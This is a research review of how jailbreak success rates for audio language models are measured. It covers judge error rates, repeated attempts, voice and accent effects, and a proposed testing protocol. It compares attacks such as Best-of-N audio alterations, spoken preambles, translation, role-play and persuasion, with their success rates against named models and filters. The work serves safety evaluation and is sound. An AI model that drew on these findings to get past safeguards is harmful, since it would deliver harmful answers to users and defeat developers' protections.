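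In practice, a judge's errors are rarely independent. If a model refuses in the same words every time, the judge will usually give the same verdict, so a hundred refusals offer far fewer than a hundred chances of a new mistake. Attacks that produce varied or garbled responses offer more chances. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were real successes. In the original Best-of-N experiment, people reviewed the flagged responses, so this criticism applies mainly to tests that rely on a model judge alone.

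That correction can make the estimate too low. Take the earlier judge, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, and suppose *p* is 1% on every request. A tester who makes up to 100 attempts and stops at the first recorded success would count about 95% of requests as broken. Multiplying by 31%, the share of recorded successes that are real, lowers this to 30%, but the true ASR@100 is 63%. The tester stopped at many false successes, whereas a real attacker would have noticed that the answer was useless and tried again.

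### Equal safety, unequal scores

If α is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

$$\text{measured rate}=\text{TPR}\times\alpha+\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. In their example, attacks succeed on both systems half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. These numbers imply that the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on one system, and catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the other. Reporting only that the judge is "80% accurate" would hide this difference in its errors.

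In a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, both judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. In another of the study's comparisons, attack success rates were 24% for a Claude Haiku model and 40% for a Claude Sonnet model under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a GPT judge, which reversed the ranking. The attack itself can also distort scores, since attacks that add meaningless strings of characters may be more likely to produce confused responses that judges wrongly flag as harmful.

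### Eight attacks under three judges

The study by Nguyen and colleagues, which earlier sections cited for its repeated requests to Llama 2, was mainly a comparison of judges. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the same 50 requests each time. They scored the results with a keyword rule, a fine-tuned classifier, and a larger Qwen3 model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. Averaging over the three target models gives these success rates:

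| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a second model revises the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (a fictional scenario) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG (a searched string of characters) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (a genetic search for prompts) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
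| Persuasive wording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful example dialogues | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack ranks first under the keyword rule and last under the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final responses to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counted those 31 as successes because none contained a refusal.

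The other disagreements are harder to settle. The classifier found no successes for the fictional scenarios, while the Qwen3 judge found 56 in 150 cases. But the classifier counted far more successes than the Qwen3 judge on translation, so neither is consistently stricter. Without independent human labels for each response, readers can't tell from the table which judge was right.

The judges also differed in how they handled attacks that produced several responses to a request. The keyword rule counted a success if any response lacked a refusal phrase, the Qwen3 judge used the highest score, and the classifier was given only the response that a separate scoring model had picked. The percentages therefore reflect how each procedure handled multiple responses as well as how it judged them.

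Changing the number of attempts reversed the ranking of two jailbreak methods on Vicuna, even though the same Qwen3 judge scored both comparisons. At first, rewriting had a recorded success rate of 64%, using five separate searches with up to five revisions each, and DeepInception had 32%, using one response per request. Nguyen and colleagues then cut rewriting to one search and gave DeepInception five responses, and the rates became 16% for rewriting and 66% for DeepInception. Because rewriting lost both starting points and attempts, the test can't show how much of the change came from the number of responses alone.

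The judges also disagreed about the repeated plain requests to Llama 2. The Qwen3 judge put the success rate at 50%, close to the 42% from the informal review by hand, but the classifier put it at 80% and the keyword rule at 100%. The 100% means only that every request eventually got a response containing none of the listed refusal phrases.

Nguyen and colleagues report no significance tests and didn't repeat the full experiment to measure how much its results vary. A rough calculation that treats the results as independent samples puts both gaps in the reversed ranking more than three standard errors from zero, so the choice of 50 requests probably doesn't explain them. But 42% and 50% differ by only four requests, and the reviewer had no formal criteria. The Qwen3 model also helped generate or select prompts for two attacks, which may have raised the final scores it gave them. The gap between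 96.0% and 2.7% is too large for these problems to matter much, particularly since reading the responses revealed an obvious cause.

### Checking the verdicts

Reading every flagged response is the most direct way to catch false successes, which matter most when *p* is low. This is often practical because most attempts fail. Reviewers also need to read a random sample of unflagged responses to check for successes the judge missed. If they reject a success that ended a run early, the tester should resume the run, or the result will understate what a persistent attacker could do.

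Human labels aren't perfect either. Three people labelled each response in the JADES developers' dataset, and their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reviewers need a written definition of success, especially for partial answers and detailed answers that are wrong.

Running the judge a second time on the same response helps only if its errors are random. With the earlier rates and *p* = 1%, requiring two positive verdicts would raise the share of recorded successes that are real from 31% to 95% if the errors were independent, but would leave it at 31% if the judge misclassified the same responses every time. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removed the inconsistency that Monteuuis and colleagues measured, but this makes errors repeatable without correcting them.

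Using several different judges also may not correct scoring errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were still consistently wrong. Collecting several flagged responses to each request worked better. If each flagged response had an independent 31% chance of being a real success, five would include at least one real success about 85% of the time. But if the model never complies with a request, every flagged response to it is an error, no matter how many are collected.

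### Correcting the rate

A tester who knows a judge's error rates can rearrange the formula for the measured rate to estimate the true one:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model judges, estimating the two error rates from human-labelled responses. In the earlier example, subtracting the FPR of 2% from the measured rate of 2.88% and dividing the result by 0.88 gives the true rate of 1%.

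When successes are rare, a small error in the estimated FPR can make the corrected rate badly wrong. If the FPR were really 1% but the tester believed it was 2%, a measured rate of 1.89% would be corrected to an impossible −0.1%. Even labelling 500 failures might not estimate the FPR precisely enough. If the judge wrongly flagged 10 of them, the 95% interval for the FPR would run from about 1% to just under 4%. With a measured rate of 2.88%, the true rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 2%. For low rates, reading the flagged responses is usually more informative than correcting the total.

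Correcting several models' scores with the same judge error rates can make a comparison between them worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, one judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate was 0.09 for answers from a Gemma model and 0.38 for answers from a Qwen model. A correction that used the same error rates for both models identified the wrong one as more accurate, with high apparent confidence. The questions were not about jailbreaks, but the same algebra applies to jailbreak scoring.

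Fiedler recommends checking whether TPR minus FPR is similar for both models, but warns that this isn't sufficient. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the difference is 0.6 for two equally safe systems. Yet correcting both scores with a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% gives 0.50 for one and 0.73 for the other, widening the gap from 14 points to 23. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and attack, and correcting for any large differences.

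Reviewers also can't use the error rates for single responses directly to correct ASR@K, because the chance of wrongly counting a request as broken grows with *K*. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including how it selects among responses. Reviewers would check whether each request counted as broken has at least one harmful response, and they would also check a sample of the requests counted as unbroken.

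### Does the judge hear the speech?

In most of the published audio tests whose scoring is described here, the judge reads text. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a text classifier receives the written request and the response and returns a single verdict. In *JALMBench* (2025), GPT-4o scored the models' text responses from 1 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as a success. The judge in *AudioTrust* (2025) also receives the request's text and the response, but on its scale 1 is the worst safety failure. *JALMBench* reports agreement of 0.913 with two other model judges as evidence of reliability, but judges can agree on a wrong score.

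A text judge is at no disadvantage when the audio model answers in text. If the model answers only in speech, someone has to transcribe the answer before a text judge can score it, and the transcription can change the verdict. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) tested this with 100 harmless spoken conversations and 24,000 altered versions, each with one unsafe turn. The judges scored each conversation's safety from 0 to 1. Ivry and Watanabe measured sensitivity as the smallest drop in average score from the harmless conversations to any of five severity levels.

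A Llama 3.1 8B judge had a sensitivity of 0.457 when it read the exact words, but only 0.282 and 0.288 when it read transcripts from two versions of Whisper, a speech recognition system. The two versions got only about 2% and 5% of the words wrong in the unsafe turns. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that a few words contain most of the evidence of harm, so a small number of errors can remove it. That may not be the full explanation, since the judge's sensitivity was no higher with the version that made fewer errors. Average word error doesn't show which words were wrong or whether the transcript preserved the structure of the conversation.

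Letting the judge hear the speech didn't reliably help. Audio Flamingo 3, an open audio model, had a sensitivity of 0.154 when given only the sound and about 0.28 when given a correct transcript, with or without the sound. That is no better than the Llama judge reading Whisper's transcripts. Another model, MERaLiON, was most sensitive with sound alone. In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.08 with either sound or a correct transcript, but only 0.015 with a transcript made by the more accurate version of Whisper.

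These results are good evidence that transcription can affect a safety score, but they don't give an error rate for jailbreak tests. The conversations were synthetic, and much of the unsafe content was social, such as harassment or hate, where tone may matter more than in instructions. Human listeners also made mistakes, missing 3% of the unsafe conversations in a sample and marking 15% of the harmless ones as unsafe.

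In audio tests, the model may also mishear a harmful request and answer a harmless one instead. A keyword rule will record this as a success. A judge that compares the answer with the original request should record a failure, but that result wouldn't show that the safeguards worked. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) checks that the model understood the speech before scoring the safety of its response.

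## What do existing tests of audio models show, and how many trials do they rest on?

Three studies together tested about 25 audio models and got harmful answers from every one. Most of the published rates of harmful answers rest on a single response to each recording, and many of the highest come from trying dozens or thousands of different recordings of the same request. The models are mostly small open ones or commercial ones from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current voice assistants.

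### What differs between two recordings

Someone who sends the same text twice changes nothing except the model's random draws. Two recordings of the same sentence can also differ in:

- the speaker's voice and accent
- speed, pitch and volume
- background noise, music or other voices
- compression by a phone line or file format
- random variation in the speech-synthesis software, if a program reads the request.

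The service adds two more differences, because it may filter the sound before the model receives it and may answer in text or speech.

The best evidence on voices comes from *JALMBench*, which covers 12 models and 246 harmful requests. Its developers used Google's speech software to read every request in a neutral American voice. They then made versions with other genders, accents and synthesizers, and six PhD students read some of the requests aloud. The table shows success rates (%) for a selection of the models when the request was simply spoken, with no jailbreak added:

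| Model | Default voice | British | Indian | Australian | Three other synthesizers | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.3–4.1 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 6.1–8.1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3 | 8.9 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 6.9–7.7 | 7.2 |
| Spirit LM | 27.2 | 39.8 | 38.6 | 40.2 | 27.2–34.0 | 26.9 |
| SALMONN | 38.6 | 19.1 | 35.8 | 34.6 | 37.8–39.0 | 33.5 |
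| Average of all 12 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 24.5 | 23.8 | 21.9–22.8 | 21.5 |

The voice makes little difference on average because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. A British accent halved SALMONN's rate, while all three accents raised Spirit LM's by more than 11 percentage points. Each figure rests on 246 requests, so chance would rarely produce gaps that large, but it could easily produce Gemini's range of 4.1% to 8.1%, a difference of ten requests.

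The developers conclude from these figures in their introduction that non-American accents tend to raise the success rate, but they later write that accents have minimal effect. Neither conclusion fits SALMONN, whose rate fell with every accent. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025), another collection of altered recordings, apparently found instead that certain accents made SALMONN models notably less robust, according to the survey in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*. Both results could be right, since one synthetic voice is a small sample of an accent.

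GPT-4o-Audio gave harmful answers to 8 requests in the default voice and to between 8 and 10 in each of the eight other synthetic voices. If each success had been due to independent chance, the count would typically have changed by two or three from voice to voice. The counts varied less than that, so the same few requests probably succeeded in almost every voice, though the published totals don't identify them. If so, an attacker would gain little by changing the voice and trying again a few times.

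Changing the speech software moved the average by less than one point, but this doesn't measure how much two runs of the same program differ. They can differ audibly. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* checked its synthetic recordings with a speech recognizer and regenerated the unclear ones until they passed, which works only if the program produces different audio each time. Inaudible differences can matter too, since they lowered the repeat rate of successful Best-of-N recordings from about 15% to 10%.

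### The effect of one alteration

Hughes and colleagues changed the speed, pitch, volume, echo and background sound of recordings one at a time. No single change raised the attack's success rate on plain requests by more than about 5 percentage points. The rate fell close to zero when recordings played at more than three times normal speed, probably because the models couldn't understand them. Background speech rarely helped, while noise and music worked best when they were quieter than the request. Volume and pitch had no consistent effect.

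Even the 5-point difference may be an overestimate, because it's the largest of many. If the true rate were 3% at every setting and each request got one response, the best of 20 settings would score about 2.5 points above the true rate by luck with 159 requests. With the 74 requests that rate limits allowed on GPT-4o, it would score nearly 4 points above.

None of these experiments gives a separate figure for compression. Hughes and colleagues did ask Gemini and GPT-4o to identify differences between clips, and both recognized changes in compression about half the time.

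Filters can have a much larger effect than any of these alterations. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* reports that VoiceShield, a program that screens recordings before the model receives them, cut the success rate of openly worded jailbreaks from 17.6% to 0.4%. In *JALMBench*, a filter on the models' responses cut the rate for plainly spoken requests from 21.5% to 0.4%. Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter because an attacker would do the same. Their Gemini results therefore don't measure how vulnerable a product is when it keeps the filter on.

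These tests don't measure the effect of spoken output. GPT-4o's Realtime service returns both speech and text, but Hughes and colleagues scored only the text.

### What thousands of altered recordings add

For the main Best-of-N audio test, Hughes and colleagues had people read the 159 requests aloud. A program then altered the recordings with random combinations of changes to speed, pitch, volume, background speech, noise and music. The researchers tried up to 7,200 altered versions of each request, sampling one response per version at a temperature of 1 with a limit of 200 tokens. The final success rates were 59% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% for GPT-4o Realtime (72% in the paper's introduction) and 87% for DiVA, an open model built on Llama 3 8B.

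These are ASR@7,200 figures for models from 2024. The published error bars come from shuffling the order of each request's attempts, so they shrink to zero at 7,200 attempts, where every order gives the same result. They don't include the uncertainty from the choice of requests. If the 159 requests were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% interval would be roughly 51% to 67% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 63% to 78% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

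Some of these successes would have come from repetition alone. To measure this, Hughes and colleagues sent each unaltered recording 500 times at a temperature of 1. Best-of-N, also with 500 attempts, succeeded on 3 times as many requests on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as many on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because the number of attempts was equal, this is strong evidence that altering the sound helped.

Hughes and colleagues also describe the models as generally robust to individual alterations but vulnerable to repeated sampling of combinations. This difference comes largely from the number of attempts. They applied 480 random combinations to every request on the two Gemini models, and no combination worked on more than 4% of the requests. One combination, used once, is therefore about as weak as one simple alteration.

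The data from their classifier test support this. The test included 902 successful recordings, which the researchers describe as all the successes in a subset of the same experiment. If that subset covered one model and one voice, about 1.2% of its attempts succeeded.

They also repeated the 480 combinations with different voices and compared how often each request succeeded. The same requests tended to be hard on both Gemini models, with a correlation of 0.58 for human readers and between 0.65 and 1.00 for five synthetic voices. A request's difficulty therefore seems to carry over partly from one model to another, though how much depends on the voice.

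### The search for an alteration that works on every request

An attacker would save many attempts with one alteration that worked on any recording. Besides the 480 random combinations, Hughes and colleagues tried three more systematic searches:

- They combined the two best settings of each alteration in every possible way. The best combination broke 5% of requests on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.
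- They built up a chain of alterations step by step, keeping the best of up to 50 candidates each time. The success rate rose on the 60 recordings used for the search, but most versions did worse than unaltered audio on new ones.
- They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts a set of candidates toward the ones that score best. It made no steady progress, even on borderline requests that broke about half the time when repeated.

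The results of the step-by-step search look like regression to the mean. Suppose each candidate got one response per recording and all 50 had a true success rate of 20%. The top scorer would typically score over 30% on 60 recordings, then fall back to about 20% on new ones. A search this noisy could also miss a small real improvement.

The test of 480 combinations is better evidence that strong universal alterations are rare. A combination that worked on a tenth of attempts would have had less than a 1% chance of succeeding on so few of the 159 requests. But the test can't rule out a more effective combination outside the 480.

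The search failed only for changes to the sound. Hughes and colleagues also used a language model to write introductory passages, which they converted to speech and placed before each request. The best of 164 passages got Gemini 1.5 Flash to comply with 76.7% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 34%. Luck in choosing the best passage can't explain the Flash result, because all 164 averaged 33.8% on that model. When sent as text, the same passages averaged 5.4%. Each average rests on roughly 26,000 attempts, so random sampling can't explain that gap either.

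Adding a spoken passage to the request also let Best-of-N reach the same success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro in 31 attempts that it reached in 6,000 without the passage. So the number of attempts an audio jailbreak needs depends greatly on the words that accompany the request.

*Acoustic Interference* (2026) claims to have found a universal audio attack, which the 2024 search couldn't. The earlier failure therefore doesn't show that universal audio attacks are impossible. The paper compares its attack with nine earlier methods on 11 models, including several generations of Gemini. The comparison lists what the paper calls "query time", apparently the number of queries, which is 6 for one earlier attack and 32 for another. Many comparisons leave out this useful information, but including it doesn't make the success rates comparable.

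### Twenty recordings against one rewritten request

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, from May 2026, compares attacks on ten open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The researchers used the same 100 harmful requests and greedy decoding throughout. Three of the attacks used a language model to rewrite the request before a program read it aloud. Each of these three attacks got one attempt per request.

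The other two were versions of Best-of-N with 20 recordings per request, and one success was enough. The "signal" version altered the sound of one English recording, while the "acoustic" version asked the speech program for different accents, emotions, ages, genders, speeds and languages. The table gives average results for undefended models. The last column divides the time per request by the success rate:

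| Attack | Attempts per request | Success rate | Seconds per request | Seconds per broken request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7.1% | 3.3 | 47 |
| Openly worded jailbreak | 1 | 17.6% | 10.7 | 61 |
| Role-play | 1 | 37.6% | 11.9 | 32 |
| Harmless filler around the request | 1 | 16.5% | 11.2 | 68 |
| Signal Best-of-N | 20 | 22.3% | 58.5 | 262 |
| Acoustic Best-of-N | 20 | 45.8% | 74.8 | 163 |

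The researchers call acoustic Best-of-N the strongest attack in their study, but they compare its ASR@20 with role-play's ASR@1. The first of the 20 acoustic recordings always used the default voice, so with one attempt acoustic Best-of-N should score about the same as no attack (7%), far below role-play. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar reversal between two text attacks when they changed the number and arrangement of attempts. With 20 different rewrites per request, role-play might have beaten acoustic Best-of-N overall. Even with one attempt, it scored higher than acoustic Best-of-N did with 20 on three of the ten models, namely Qwen3-Omni and both versions of Voxtral.

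The word "acoustic" is also misleading. Only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English, because the attack translated the request whenever it picked another language. The higher rate could therefore come from translation as much as from the voice. The VoiceShield guard barely reduced the attack's success rate, from 45.8% to 44.1%. The researchers conclude that the guard handles changes in speech poorly, but it might instead handle other languages poorly.

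The signal version is better evidence about the effect of sound because the words stayed the same. Under greedy decoding, 20 identical copies of a recording would have left the rate near 7%, so most of the increase to 22.3% must have come from altering the audio. In a sample of the altered recordings, a speech recognizer got an average of 1.9% of the words wrong, so they remained easy to understand.

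The researchers argue that success rates alone exaggerate how practical an attack is, and their timings support this. Acoustic Best-of-N took more than six times as long as role-play per request, and about five times as long per successful jailbreak. The times would differ on other hardware, and an attacker who can run attempts in parallel may not care about the extra time.

### The design of eight audio tests

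The table lists each experiment separately because the number of attempts can vary widely within a paper. "Any" means that a request counted as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Requests | Recordings per request | Attempts per recording | Temperature | Success rule | Judge | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, Best-of-N | 159 | Up to 7,200 altered versions of a human reading | 1 | 1 | Any | GPT-4o, with human review of flagged responses | Error bars for order of attempts only |
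| Hughes and colleagues, unaltered audio | 159 | 1 | 500 | 1 | Any | Same | Same |
| *JALMBench*, voices | 246 | 1 in each voice, scored separately | 1 (implied) | Not stated in main text | Single response | GPT-4o, score of 4 or 5 | None in main text |
| *JALMBench*, persuasion | 246 | 40 rewordings | 1 (implied) | Not stated in main text | Any | Same | None in main text |
| *JALMBench*, Best-of-N | 246 | 600 altered versions | 1 (implied) | Not stated in main text | Any (implied) | Same | None in main text |
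| *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, rewritten requests | 100 | 1 for each attack | 1 | Greedy | Single response | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Not stated |
| *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, signal Best-of-N | 100 | 20 altered versions | 1 | Greedy | Any | Same | Not stated |
| *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, acoustic Best-of-N | 100 | 20 synthetic readings | 1 | Greedy | Any | Same | Not stated |

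Only the test of unaltered audio gave a model the same recording more than once. The others can show how often attacks succeed across many recordings, but not whether a particular recording jailbreaks a model reliably or succeeded by chance.

Both *JALMBench* and *Audio Jailbreak* (2025) come with published datasets of attack recordings, so another tester could run that check by sending the exact files repeatedly. *Audio Jailbreak* also includes a toolkit for generating altered versions.

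### Which published conclusions hold up?

Good evidence shows that small changes to the sound can help a jailbreak succeed. Hughes and colleagues found this effect when they compared altered and unaltered audio with equal numbers of attempts, and a similar effect appeared in the later test of ten open models, which used greedy decoding. The size of the effect on current commercial models is still unknown.

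Some rankings of attacks also hold despite the difference in attempts. *JALMBench* reports a 96.2% success rate for AdvWave, which revises the request for up to 30 rounds. That is higher than the rate it reports for Best-of-N, even though Best-of-N had 600 attempts.

It is unclear how far ahead AdvWave is, because the figures for two other attacks conflict. A summary table lists Best-of-N at 54.2% and SSJ, which spells out a harmful word in audio, at 88.9%. But the text on attack times places Best-of-N above 60% and SSJ near 40%. The two column headings may have been swapped.

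Persuasion succeeded on 90.4% of requests, compared with 42.3% for DAN, a fixed role-play template, but persuasion had 40 attempts per request and DAN had one. If every request were equally easy, an average success rate of 5.7% per attempt would be enough to produce 90.4% after 40 attempts. Requests differ, so the true average could be much higher. Without the rate per attempt, readers can't tell whether persuasive wording works better than DAN or scored higher only because it had more attempts.

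Judge errors could also inflate the results from many attempts. *JALMBench* compared the judge with human labels on 180 responses and reports a false-positive rate of 1.7%. If errors were independent and occurred at that rate, the judge would almost certainly mark at least one of 600 harmless responses as a success, though it probably makes fewer errors on plain refusals. Even in the single-attempt results, that rate could account for about half of the eight successes on GPT-4o-Audio.

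The claim that spoken requests are riskier than written ones rests mostly on one model. On average, the 12 models in *JALMBench* gave harmful answers to 21.5% of plain requests in audio and 17.0% in text. For LLaMA-Omni, the rates were 58.9% and 9.6%, a gap far too large to be chance. Without LLaMA-Omni, the average difference for the other 11 models is only about half a point. These results show that a particular model's safety training in text can largely fail to carry over to speech.

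The developers also conclude that models which convert speech into discrete tokens keep their text safeguards better than models which use continuous features. They base this on a close look at three models, one of which, GLM-4-Voice, uses discrete tokens. They report nearly identical success rates for it in text (18.7%) and audio (19.5%). But the table of voices lists 26.4% for GLM-4-Voice in audio, apparently for the same recordings, and between 24.8% and 32.5% for the other voices. Replacing 26.4% with 19.5% also explains why the average for all 12 models is 22.1% in one place and 21.5% elsewhere.

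The two figures differ by 17 requests, which could be due to separate runs or a mistake. If 26.4% is right, the gap between text and audio is nearly 8 points instead of less than one, and the main example for the conclusion no longer supports it. Running the same recordings several times would have shown whether random variation could produce a difference that large.

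## What repeated-trial protocol would give a reliable success rate for an audio model?

A reliable success rate requires many requests, several recordings of each, and more than one attempt with at least some of the recordings. It also requires an uncertainty interval that accounts for attempts on the same request tending to have similar outcomes. None of the eight audio tests compared earlier meets all of these conditions.

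Published guidance covers most of the steps, but mainly for text models. The parts about voices and recordings, the call counts, and the invented examples extend that guidance. The protocol as a whole is untested.

### Step 1: Define the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend starting from a threat model that states what counts as a success, what requests an attacker might make, and under what conditions. For an audio model, the conditions include who is speaking, how many attempts the attacker gets, what changes between attempts, the model version, the decoding settings and any filters. A full definition of the success rate might be "the share of HarmBench-style requests on which this version of the model, with default settings and filters on, gives a harmful answer at least once in ten attempts, each spoken by a different adult in English".

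The tester also has to decide whether the rate describes only the requests in the test or all similar requests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows that they require different calculations of uncertainty. The benchmark rate is enough for a developer who reruns a list of known jailbreaks after a repair, but a claim that the model is safe requires the generalized rate. The same choice applies to voices because a rate for five synthetic voices may not hold for speakers in general.

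Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, advises against lowering the temperature to make results vary less, unless the lower temperature is itself the subject of the test. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) turns each of those chances into exactly 0 or 1. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating each question can't reduce that variance.

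### Step 2: Combine every request with every voice

The test should include every request in every voice, so that no voice looks safer only because it got easier requests. Someone should check the recordings before the test, as human annotators did for the synthetic speech in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025). The same standard must apply to every voice, and nobody should discard a recording after seeing the model's response to it.

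Suppose the test has *n* requests, *v* recordings of each request and *m* attempts with each recording. The variance of the average success rate is

$$\frac{A}{n}+\frac{B}{nv}+\frac{C}{nvm}$$

*A* measures how much the success probability varies between requests, *B* how much it varies between recordings of the same request, and *C* how much chance affects attempts with the same recording. Miller and *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding tests, both use a version of this formula without the middle term. That term, for recordings, follows from the same reasoning. More attempts per recording shrink only the last term, more recordings per request shrink the last two, and more requests shrink all three.

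A hypothetical model might have an average success rate of 15%, with *A* = 0.03, *B* = 0.02 and *C* = 0.0775. Two attempts with the same recording would then have different outcomes 15.5% of the time, which is twice *C*. Two attempts with different recordings of the same request would differ 19.5% of the time, which is twice the sum of *B* and *C*. With different requests, they would differ 25.5% of the time, which is twice the sum of all three.

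The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error that chance adds to the measured rate. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. With 159 requests, the formula gives:

| Recordings per request | Attempts per recording | Total attempts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 159 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,590 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 5 | 1,590 | 1.7 |
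| 10 | 1 | 1,590 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 15,900 | 1.4 |

For the same 1,590 attempts, using ten recordings of each request once gives a more precise average than using one recording ten times. Another tenfold increase would add little precision, as the final row shows. Even with unlimited recordings and attempts, the error would stay near 1.4 points because the test has only 159 requests.

Repetition looks fairly useful with these values, but a real model might differ. If most requests nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, *A* could be 0.10, with *B* at 0.01 and *C* at 0.0175. The average success rate and the error from one attempt per request would be the same as before. But ten recordings of each request would lower the error only from 2.8 to 2.5 points, so a tester with such a model should spend the money on more requests instead.

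#### When a voice affects every request

The formula assumes that a recording's effect is specific to its request. If a model is more compliant with one voice on all requests, adding requests doesn't average that out. The variance of the success rate then includes an extra term *D*/*w*, where *D* is the variance between voices and *w* is the number of voices. With *D* = 0.002 and two voices, this term alone gives an error of 3.2 points. Combined with the 1.6 points from ten recordings per request, the total error is 3.5 points. Using ten voices instead of two would reduce it to 2.1.

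A *D* of 0.002 is plausible for some models. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which measures how often audio models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful, found that MiMo-V2-Omni refused 48.1% of requests in male voices and 41.7% in female voices. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% and 41.8%. Half the squared difference between the two rates estimates *D*, which gives about 0.002 for MiMo-V2-Omni and 0.003 for Qwen3-Omni. But some of each gap may be chance, and voice may affect refusals of harmless requests differently from jailbreaks. The nearly constant results for GPT-4o-Audio in *JALMBench* suggest a much smaller *D* for that model.

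If the tester wants the rate for only two particular voices, this term drops out. It matters when a paper tests two voices and draws a conclusion about speech in general.

#### Choosing the number of recordings

Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per problem from the costs of a new problem and a new run. Applied to recordings, their reasoning gives

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{C}{B}\times\frac{\text{cost of a recording}}{\text{cost of an attempt}}}$$

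In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, speech software took about 0.3 seconds to read a plain request aloud, and the model and judge together took 3.0 seconds per attempt. With these times and the made-up values of *B* and *C*, the best number of attempts per recording, *m*, is 0.6, which rounds up to one. If a human reading cost 25 times as much as an attempt, the best *m* would be about 10.

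However, a test with one attempt per recording can't separate the effect of the recording from chance. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per problem, mainly to estimate the sources of variation. An audio pilot could use 50 requests, two recordings of each and two attempts per recording, for 200 calls. Counting disagreements between pairs of attempts, as in the example, gives rough estimates of *A*, *B* and *C*. The pilot can show whether requests or random sampling cause most of the variation, but it is too small to measure *B* precisely.

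### Step 3: Fix the number of attempts and keep every outcome

The tester should fix the number of attempts in advance and complete them all, even after a success. Stopping early inflates estimates for small numbers of attempts, as happened in the Best-of-N runs. Nguyen and colleagues add that when a judge's verdict ends a run, the judge also determines which responses the model generates. Two judges then can't score the same set of responses, because the stricter one would have let the run continue.

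A written rule should also cover attempts that return nothing usable. The tester should count an empty or filtered reply as a failed attack, because the system produced it. If a network error interrupts an attempt, the tester should resend it and record the error. Zhou and colleagues planned 16,000 runs and got no response to five of them, all for one model on one problem. They removed that problem for every model and reported that this changed no model's score by more than 0.72 points.

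Testers should send the calls in random order. If a tester finishes all the attempts with one voice on Monday and starts another on Tuesday, a change to the service overnight will look like an effect of the voice. Testers should also log the request, voice, exact audio file, time, settings, full response and verdict for every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their critique because logs from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

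### Step 4: Add controls

A success rate for speech doesn't show whether speech caused the successes, so the tester should also send the same requests as text, with the same number of attempts. Speech can succeed more or less often than text. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) reports that refusal rates for openly harmful requests stayed high when the requests were given as audio instead of text, and rose for Gemini models.

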